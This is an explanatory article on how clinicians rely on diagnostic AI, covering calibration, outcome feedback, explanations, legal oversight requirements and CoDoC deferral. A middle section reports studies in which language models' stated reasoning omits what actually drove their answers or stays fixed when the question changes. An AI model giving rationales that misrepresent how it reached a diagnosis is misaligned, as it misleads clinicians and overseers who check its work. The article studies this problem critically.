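An AI can be perfectly calibrated without helping the radiologist decide which images to check. For example, it could be right 90% of the time and report 90% confidence on every image. Suppose another AI is also calibrated and equally accurate, but reports 98% confidence on 800 images and 58% on the other 200. It gets 784 of the first group and 116 of the second right, for a total of 900. The radiologist from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, could take over the 200 doubtful images and get 160 of them right, raising the total to 944.

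If the AI were overconfident and reported 90% confidence on those 200 images, she would leave them to the AI and the total would stay at 900. The gain also depends on her being accurate on the images the AI often gets wrong. If she were right on only 55% of them, taking them over would lower the total to 894.

Clinicians also have to interpret the numbers correctly. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to interpret probabilities and even a system's overall accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, seeing the classifier's probabilities made radiologists less accurate when the classifier was uncertain, which is when they should have relied on their own reading.

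One possible reason is that those figures were probabilities of disease, which are easily confused with confidence in an answer. If only 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, a 50% probability from a calibrated classifier means it has found strong evidence of one, enough to raise the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. A radiologist could reasonably take that number as a reason to look again or as a sign that the classifier has no idea.

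A hospital can instead run the same case through a language model several times and see how often the answer changes. Lopez and colleagues found that most models repeated the most dangerous of a clinician's suggestions in only a minority of runs, so inconsistency was a useful warning sign in their experiment. Rerunning a case can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

The trial in which physicians saw a traffic light for each of ChatGPT's recommendations tested a similar signal, based on other models' ratings instead of repeated runs. But the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark scores, so the trial can't separate the effect of the case-by-case warnings from the effect of general information about the model.

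### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors who aren't told about an AI's weak spots might still discover them from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

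The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the percentage of patients who recovered with the drug minus the percentage who recovered without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
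| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated more of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

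The physicians' treatment decisions help explain the first result. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Because they gave more of these patients a drug that worked, about 65% recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" patients. A physician who looked only at which group recovered more often would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

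This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or whether they received the drug. Vinas and colleagues point to an illusion of causality. When doctors give a drug often and patients often recover, the doctors can easily credit the drug without checking how many patients recover without it.

The rating scale may have exaggerated these errors. A physician who misread the question and gave the percentage of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70, close to the average for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments. That mistake would not explain why ratings were about 20 points lower for the other group.

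It is also unclear how much the result has to do with AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, non-physicians made the same mistakes when the instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how often they followed its labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the labels may have been reasonable, given an unfamiliar disease and no other information. In practice, doctors know more about their patients and could notice that something was wrong.

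In other ways, learning is harder in a clinic. Doctors don't usually see 60 outcomes in a row, each immediately after the decision. The AI's answer can also determine which outcomes they see. If it reports no cancer and the radiologist agrees, the patient probably won't have a biopsy, and a missed tumour may not be found for years. If it wrongly reports cancer, a biopsy soon reveals the mistake. A radiologist who learned only from the results that came back would see many of the AI's false alarms and few of its misses.

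### Showing radiologists their scores

A hospital could calculate an AI's reliability for its doctors instead of leaving them to work it out. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with eight radiologists who looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspicious area. Biopsies had established the right answer for every test case.

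In the first part, the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's answer to each and made a final decision. At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page showing how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their minds and whether those changes had been right. It also compared the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) of the radiologist alone, the radiologist with AI and the AI alone. They answered a question about the page to show that they had read it, then diagnosed 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start.

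| Accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feedback (75 cases) | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| After the feedback (100 cases) | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |

The radiologists with AI scored 3.4 points higher after the feedback, but the AI alone scored 6.7 points higher on the same cases, so they were probably easier. On the fifty cases that appeared in both parts, which allow a fairer comparison, the teams' AUROC was 0.711 before the feedback and 0.708 after it, compared with 0.763 for the AI alone. The radiologists followed the AI more often in the second part, but Chen and colleagues had both given them feedback and shown them the AI's answer first, so either change could be the cause.

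They conclude that the teams did worse than the AI because the radiologists relied on it too little. The averages fit that explanation but are less certain than they look. The AI was right on 52 of 75 cases in the first part, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 59% to 80%. The paper's interval is narrower, from 64.7% to 73.8%, because its analysis drew 400 readings at a time, as if there had been many more cases.

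The feedback also gave the radiologists little information about where the AI went wrong. A radiologist who learns that the AI is more accurate than she is has a reason to follow it more, but no help in choosing when. In the first part of the study, the AI was right in 33 of the 37 cases where it reported no cancer, but in only 19 of the 38 where it reported cancer. If the feedback had included these two figures, the radiologists would have known which of the AI's answers to doubt. Even so, they might not have done any better on those cases, since only about 45% of their own reports of cancer were right when they worked alone.

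Chen and colleagues outperformed the AI alone by taking a majority vote of the radiologists' final decisions. This suggests the radiologists' remaining errors differed enough to cancel out, but few hospitals could have several radiologists read every scan.

### Better choices or less use

If doctors accept fewer of an AI's mistakes after a hospital warns them about those mistakes, they may have become better at spotting bad advice or may be rejecting more advice of every kind. RAIR and RSR can separate these effects. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, only the AI was right on 80, only the clinician on 60, and both on 845. The table shows how a warning could affect a clinician who previously accepted 70% of good corrections and kept half of her correct diagnoses when the AI disagreed.

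| | RAIR | RSR | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 931 |
| After it, she trusts the AI less across the board | 0.5 | 0.7 | 927 |
| After it, she recognises more of the bad advice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 943 |

One of the two responses makes the team perform slightly worse, but her RSR is the same after either. Both would therefore look successful in a study that measured only how often doctors resist bad advice.

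Blanket distrust of the AI is particularly likely to raise scores in trials that plant errors. Suppose good advice adds 10 points to a doctor's score on a case and bad advice takes away 20. In a trial where half the advice is bad, a warning that made doctors ignore the AI would raise the average by 5 points. In a hospital where 5% of the advice is bad, the same warning would lower it by 8.5 points. The traffic-light trial planted errors in three of six vignettes, so its 7.6-point gain could have come from doctors choosing better when to follow the AI, using it less overall, or both. The light did at least differ from case to case, which gave doctors a basis for choosing.

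Rejecting good advice isn't always a mistake, though. In one version of Bansal and colleagues' game, Marvin was right on 30% of the objects in its weak spot, and there were more rounds in which it was right but most workers rejected its answer. Rejecting its answer was sensible for an object in the weak spot, because accepting would have lost 10 cents on average (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 16). A doctor who knows an AI's weak spot will likewise sometimes overrule it when it is right. Her RAIR will fall, and whether her patients are better off depends on how many wrong answers she overrules along with the right ones.

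## Seeing the AI's reasoning

A doctor who knows an AI's weak spots knows better which answers to check, but she still needs something to check them against. Many systems therefore give a reason with each answer. If an AI says the 68-year-old man with the fever has pneumonia, the reason can take several forms.

### What clinicians see

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor sees | What she can check |
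|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Colours over the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction | Whether the coloured area is in the lung |
| Feature weights | A list of measurements, each with a number for how far it raised or lowered the risk | Whether the measurements are right and relevant |
| Similar cases | A typical X-ray of pneumonia, or past patients who resemble this one | Whether the resemblance matters medically |
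| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing for pneumonia | Whether the findings it mentions are in the record |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A sequence of steps from the findings to the diagnosis | Whether each step follows |
| Cited sources | Links to guidelines or research papers | Whether the source exists and supports the claim |

Heatmaps and feature weights usually come from a separate calculation made after the prediction. One common method, LIME, hides parts of the input at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, one piece of text after another. The reasons can have produced the answer only if the model writes them first (chain-of-thought), and even then they may not have.

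Clinicians generally like explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta, 45 of whom agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust in it. In interviews, seven of 11 clinicians preferred recommendations linked to evidence. But the study used mock-up alerts and didn't measure accuracy. More trust helps a patient only when the AI is right, so clinicians' preference for explanations is, on its own, a weak argument for showing them.

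### The argument for showing reasons

The better argument is that doctors who can see an AI's reasons will catch its mistakes. It has four premises:

1. The reasons shown are the ones that produced the answer.
2. When the answer is wrong, the error leaves a mark in the reasons.
3. The clinician notices the mark, even when she is short of time.
4. Noticing it leads her to reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

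Losses at each stage add up. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong answers have a visible flaw, the clinician notices half of these flaws, and she rejects 90% of the answers in which she notices one. She then catches only 36 of the 100 errors (80 × 0.5 × 0.9), even though two of the three rates are high.

An explanation can expose an error even if it had nothing to do with producing the answer, so the first premise doesn't appear in this calculation. In the myasthenia gravis case that Bihorac describes, the researchers had planted the error, but the reference to a missing electromyogram could still have revealed it. A doctor doesn't need to know how the model reached a diagnosis to check whether the findings in its rationale are in the record and support that diagnosis.

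The first premise matters more when an explanation leaves something out. If a model took its diagnosis from what the doctor typed, its explanation doesn't mention this, even though every finding it cites may be true.

### Whether the reasons shown produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the AI's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. To test faithfulness, researchers might, for example, add a hidden hint to a question and see whether the model follows it without mentioning it, or cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer stays the same. According to *MamaReason* (2026), experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues showed that models' explanations can omit things that influenced their answers.

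Several groups have run such tests on medical questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes one by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed reasoning steps one at a time. Removing a step changed the model's answer only about 10% of the time, and the change improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. The study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

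In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the questions as well as the reasoning. For example, they asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such clinically meaningful edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

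That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5%, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also leave out a patient's changed age if it made no difference to the diagnosis. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the reasoning described a condition that the edited question was no longer about.

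Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning itself, for instance by deleting a step or replacing a key word, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy barely changed, but the model still had the question and could have solved it from scratch. Models did no worse when they weren't asked to reason step by step, and *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that asking for this made models less accurate at interpreting clinical text. Visible steps may matter more on difficult cases than on exam questions that a model can answer from memory.

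In a third test, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one question, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It kept that answer when the researchers deleted the jaw and palate findings, but changed it when they deleted the heart defect. Overall, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

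A concept can contribute to an answer even if removing it alone doesn't change that answer, so the test doesn't show that the other concepts were reasons the model gave but didn't use, as Bolla and colleagues conclude. For example, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia from five findings but still diagnose it from any four of them. She would score zero on this test even though she used all five, because removing any one finding wouldn't change her answer. In the newborn's case, it also isn't clear what the researchers removed. They counted DiGeorge syndrome itself as a concept whose removal changed the answer, but the case summary they print never mentions it.

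The same objection applies to their most striking result. Removing a concept changed the answer more often when the model was originally wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They take this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions, which models more often get right, tend to contain several clues to the right answer, so removing one matters less.

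The same study found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The concepts also varied widely when one model answered the same question repeatedly, although some of this variation may be different wording for the same idea. A doctor who asks twice may therefore get the same diagnosis for different stated reasons. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) likewise found that models reason inconsistently about clinically similar cases.

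Researchers disagree about what such tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical side in its title, but also cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another reporting that measured faithfulness depends on how researchers classify the reasoning. The medical tests mostly used small open models. Xu and colleagues included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but could study only those models' answers because they didn't have the reasoning text. The evidence is still good enough that doctors shouldn't assume a rationale reports how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't establish how often current leading models give unfaithful reasons.

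### Whether wrong answers come with worse reasons

Explanations can help a doctor find an AI's errors only if flaws are more common in explanations for wrong answers than for right ones. Even then, most flawed explanations may accompany right answers. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and its explanation is flawed in 60 of the 100 cases it gets wrong and 180 of the 900 it gets right. Flawed explanations are three times as common among the wrong answers, but the AI is still right in 180 of the 240 cases with a flawed explanation, or 75%.

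If the doctor overrules the AI in all 240 cases, the team gains 12 correct diagnoses if she is right on 80% of them and loses 12 if she is right on only 70%. An odd explanation is therefore a good reason to look at the case again, but not enough to justify rejecting the AI's answer.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recorded whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct on 20 radiology cases. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got four cases wrong, and its explanation was wrong in all four. Some of its correct diagnoses also came with wrong explanations. When asked for other formats, it sometimes gave a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis. These results give the second premise some support, but four errors are too few to show how reliably step-by-step reasoning exposes a mistake.

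Physicians can find problems in a model's reasoning when that is their task. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians reviewed 12 pairs of reasoning traces and marked possible biases. They were looking for faults and had no patient waiting, whereas a doctor in a clinic reads the reasoning to decide what to do next.

### Whether clinicians notice

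*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI whose fault was visible in its explanations. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause.

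The clinicians first saw two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
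|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Michigan Engineering describes one of the biased predictions, in which the model responded to signs of old age on the X-ray, such as low bone density, and predicted pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

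With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps scored 2.3 points higher than those who didn't, which would offset about a fifth of the drop in scores the model caused. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher, so heatmaps might have offset more than half of the drop or none of it. These scores can't show whether clinicians overlooked the misplaced highlights or noticed them but didn't know how to interpret them. Most hospital clinicians have little practice with heatmaps, and brief training might help, though the study didn't test that.

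The benefit of heatmaps also seems small when the AI isn't biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only 15.7% of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

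None of this evidence tests the third premise's claim about time pressure. Jabbour and colleagues ran a survey, and Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time. In the Spitzer study, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its standard answers. At 200 words a minute, the longer version takes about 38 seconds more to read, or 19 minutes over a day with 30 patients. A doctor who is running late may read only the diagnosis. Ten of the 11 clinicians Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred alerts they could opt into, which suggests that some would rarely open a long explanation.

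### Whether explanations help clinicians choose

Explanations may also make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier experiments couldn't detect this problem because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 51.1% accurate, the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, and people working with the AI and its explanations were 74.6% accurate. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

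The earlier formula for anchoring, *q* × (*A* − *H*), describes the same effect. In the hotel experiment, *A* − *H* was about 36 points, so an explanation with a *q* of 0.25 would add 9 points without anyone getting better at spotting errors. If the AI and the people were equally accurate, the same explanation would add nothing.

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which an AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

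On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%, or 88% when the AI's answer came with an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

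For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they probably noticed the AI's mistakes and became wary of it. An explanation may therefore do the least harm when the person could already see the error. None of the participants was a clinician doing clinical work, and they learned after each item whether they had been right.

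The kind of explanation can matter too. In an experiment run in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six and wrong on two. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, a box marking the area of the X-ray behind the advice and a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had named.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
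|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference when the advice was wrong could easily be chance. Overall, the physicians shown boxes were about 5 points more accurate, because most of the advice was right. But they also accepted the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The boxes seem to have made good advice more convincing rather than bad advice easier to detect. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. Radiologists had also drawn the boxes and chosen the examples by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations are faithful to an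 AI's reasoning.

A study that includes only correct advice is even less able to test whether explanations protect patients. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all of its diagnostic advice was correct. A more persuasive explanation would therefore have performed better, even if it would have been just as persuasive in support of a mistake.

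Explanations can also lead people to reject advice for poor reasons. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment where people read short biographies along with an AI's recommendations. When the explanation highlighted words related to gender instead of the task, people overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, apparently because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than their others, because people couldn't tell from the highlighted words whether the AI's answer was wrong. A doctor may have the same difficulty when a heatmap highlights a patient's shoulder.

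### Radiologists reading GPT-4's reasons

Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable result for step-by-step reasoning. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The standard format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third gave step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

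| | Standard answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Agreed with right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Agreed with right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
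| Agreed with wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Agreed with wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw its standard answers and 9.7 points higher than those who saw five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong.

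The agreement rates support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw step-by-step reasoning and in about the same share when they saw a standard answer, so the reasoning doesn't appear to have helped them catch errors. They also agreed with a right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when the reasoning was right (90.8%). Agreeing with a right diagnosis is good for patients, but this difference suggests that the radiologists weren't judging the diagnosis by the reasoning.

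Some of the advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a standard answer. One extra correct answer in 20 could raise the radiologists' average by up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this comparison excludes cases where the AI's help could have made more difference.

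The comparison between the step-by-step and standard formats is also fragile because each group had only about two dozen radiologists, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for experience and other characteristics. GPT-4 alone still outperformed all the groups of radiologists.

The poor results with five diagnoses are more surprising, because doctors routinely list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in this format and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the two groups of doctors faced different mistakes, some of which may have been harder to spot.

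A better test would keep the diagnoses the same and vary only the reasons. Researchers could write one right and one wrong diagnosis for each case, then randomise whether physicians saw each diagnosis alone, with reasons that look sound, or with reasons that contain a checkable mistake. If visible reasoning protects patients, physicians should reject more wrong diagnoses when they can see flaws in the reasoning, without accepting fewer right ones.

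### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach, which he calls evaluative AI. The software helps a person weigh several hypotheses by showing the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. Ferrario and colleagues call this hypothesis-driven decision support, and note that the AI can supply information to refine a person's judgment without making its own prediction.

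For the man with the fever, the doctor might ask about pneumonia and a lung clot. The software could list his fever and cough as evidence for pneumonia and a clear X-ray, if he had one, as evidence against it. For a lung clot, it might list a fast pulse as supporting evidence and the absence of leg swelling as opposing evidence. It wouldn't rank the two diagnoses by likelihood.

Software that makes claims about the patient and the diseases without giving a recommendation avoids some of the problems with explanations. The doctor has to reach a conclusion herself. Faithfulness also matters less, because the software isn't describing its own reasoning, and she can check its claims against the record.

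But withholding the recommendation also deprives the doctor of information. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians, and a doctor who sees only a list of evidence can't benefit fully from that accuracy. If she chooses which hypotheses to examine, the software may never mention a disease she hasn't thought of. If the software chooses, its choices could influence her almost as strongly as a recommendation.

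Existing experiments resemble this design but don't test it. Everett and colleagues' chatbot criticised each diagnosis on both lists, but it also gave its own. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw phrases supporting each of the two most likely answers. This made them less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to doubt the AI still had to solve the problem themselves, and some couldn't. Doctors who see balanced evidence on a hard case may face the same difficulty.

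The five-diagnosis format in Spitzer and colleagues' trial wasn't evaluative AI either, because it ranked the diagnoses and justified each one. A direct clinical test of evaluative AI would have doctors diagnose cases under three conditions: with an AI recommendation and the reasons for it, with the AI's evidence for and against each hypothesis but no recommendation, and without AI. Some of the AI's evidence would also need to be wrong, because a model that invents a finding can mislead a doctor without recommending anything.

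### What the law assumes

Jabbour and colleagues ran their study partly because regulators had begun to call for explanations as a safeguard against AI errors. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption wouldn't cover the X-ray classifiers described here and is more relevant to software that works from written notes.

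How much this condition assumes depends on what "the basis for a recommendation" means. If it means the patient's findings and the medical evidence, a doctor can review it even when the rationale is unfaithful. If it means whatever led the software to its answer, a language model's rationale may not reveal it, given the results on medical reasoning. On either reading, the condition concerns whether clinicians can review the basis. It protects patients only if clinicians also have the time and knowledge to do so (the third and fourth premises).

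Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes the Act as requiring users to understand how reliable an AI tool is and how likely it is to be biased.

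Awareness may not be enough, since physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors, even though they had been trained to evaluate a model's answers. Neither law specifies what share of the AI's errors clinicians must catch for their oversight to count as effective. A hospital could test its own clinicians by planting errors in practice cases and comparing their RAIR and RSR with and without the explanations.

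## Dividing the work, and keeping the skill to supervise it

When a clinician and an AI both work on every case, she spends at least as long on each one as she would alone, and the result depends on how well she judges the AI's advice. A hospital can instead assign each case to one of them. Under a deferral rule, software sends a case either to the AI, whose answer is final, or to the clinician, who doesn't see the AI's answer and so can't anchor on it. But nobody checks the cases that go to the AI, so the hospital has to know beforehand which cases to send to it.

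### Learning which cases to hand over

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system developed mainly at Google and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with a hospital's existing image classifier without altering it. To set it up, the hospital supplies the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC uses these to estimate which of the two is more reliable in each range of scores. It then sends each new case to whichever did better on past cases with similar scores.

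Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past chest X-rays with known diagnoses, and the classifier reports disease when its score is 0.5 or higher.

| Classifier's score | X-rays | Classifier right | Radiologist right | New X-rays go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 700 | 690 | 665 | Classifier |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 170 | Radiologist |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 95 | 88 | Classifier |

The classifier alone gets 925 X-rays right and the radiologist alone gets 923. With the rule, they get 690 + 170 + 95 = 955 right, and the radiologist reads 200 X-rays instead of 1,000. She reads the middle range because she did better there than the classifier, not just because the classifier was uncertain. If she had been right on only 130 of those 200, those X-rays should have stayed with the classifier.

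Counting correct answers treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. CoDoC instead maximises

*λ* × sensitivity + (1 − *λ*) × specificity

where the hospital sets *λ* between 0 and 1. Suppose that sending one range of scores to the radiologist would catch 3 more of 50 diseased patients but raise 19 more false alarms among 950 healthy ones. Sensitivity rises by 6 points and specificity falls by 2. With *λ* at 0.5, the change is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, so those cases go to the radiologist. With *λ* at 0.2, it is worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the classifier keeps them.

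A hospital may have only a few dozen past cases with the disease. Many different cut-offs would then have worked equally well on the old cases, and some of them would do badly on new ones. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing, which counts each past case as evidence about nearby scores too. Dvijotham and colleagues compared smoothing with searching directly for the best cut-offs. They found almost no difference where they had plenty of past cases, but smoothing did better on their smallest set.

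### CoDoC on past scans

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. English screening uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows the settings that Dvijotham and colleagues chose for reducing false alarms.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
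|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

CoDoC with deferral to double reading found about as many cancers as double reading alone, with fewer false alarms and a third of the work. The abstract gives a 25% reduction in false alarms, but these specificities correspond to a reduction of about a fifth (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%).

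Dvijotham and colleagues also describe deferral to one radiologist as more accurate than double reading. That claim is harder to accept, because deferral's sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test counted sensitivity as worse only if the loss exceeded 5 points, a margin that a screening programme might not accept.

Even a weak classifier could help. On American mammograms, one classifier had a specificity of only 70.0%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. CoDoC combined them and reached a specificity of 90.9%, with the same sensitivity as the radiologists and about half their reading workload. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

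The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that used chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. All five systems outperformed the radiologists. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points but did not significantly improve the two best.

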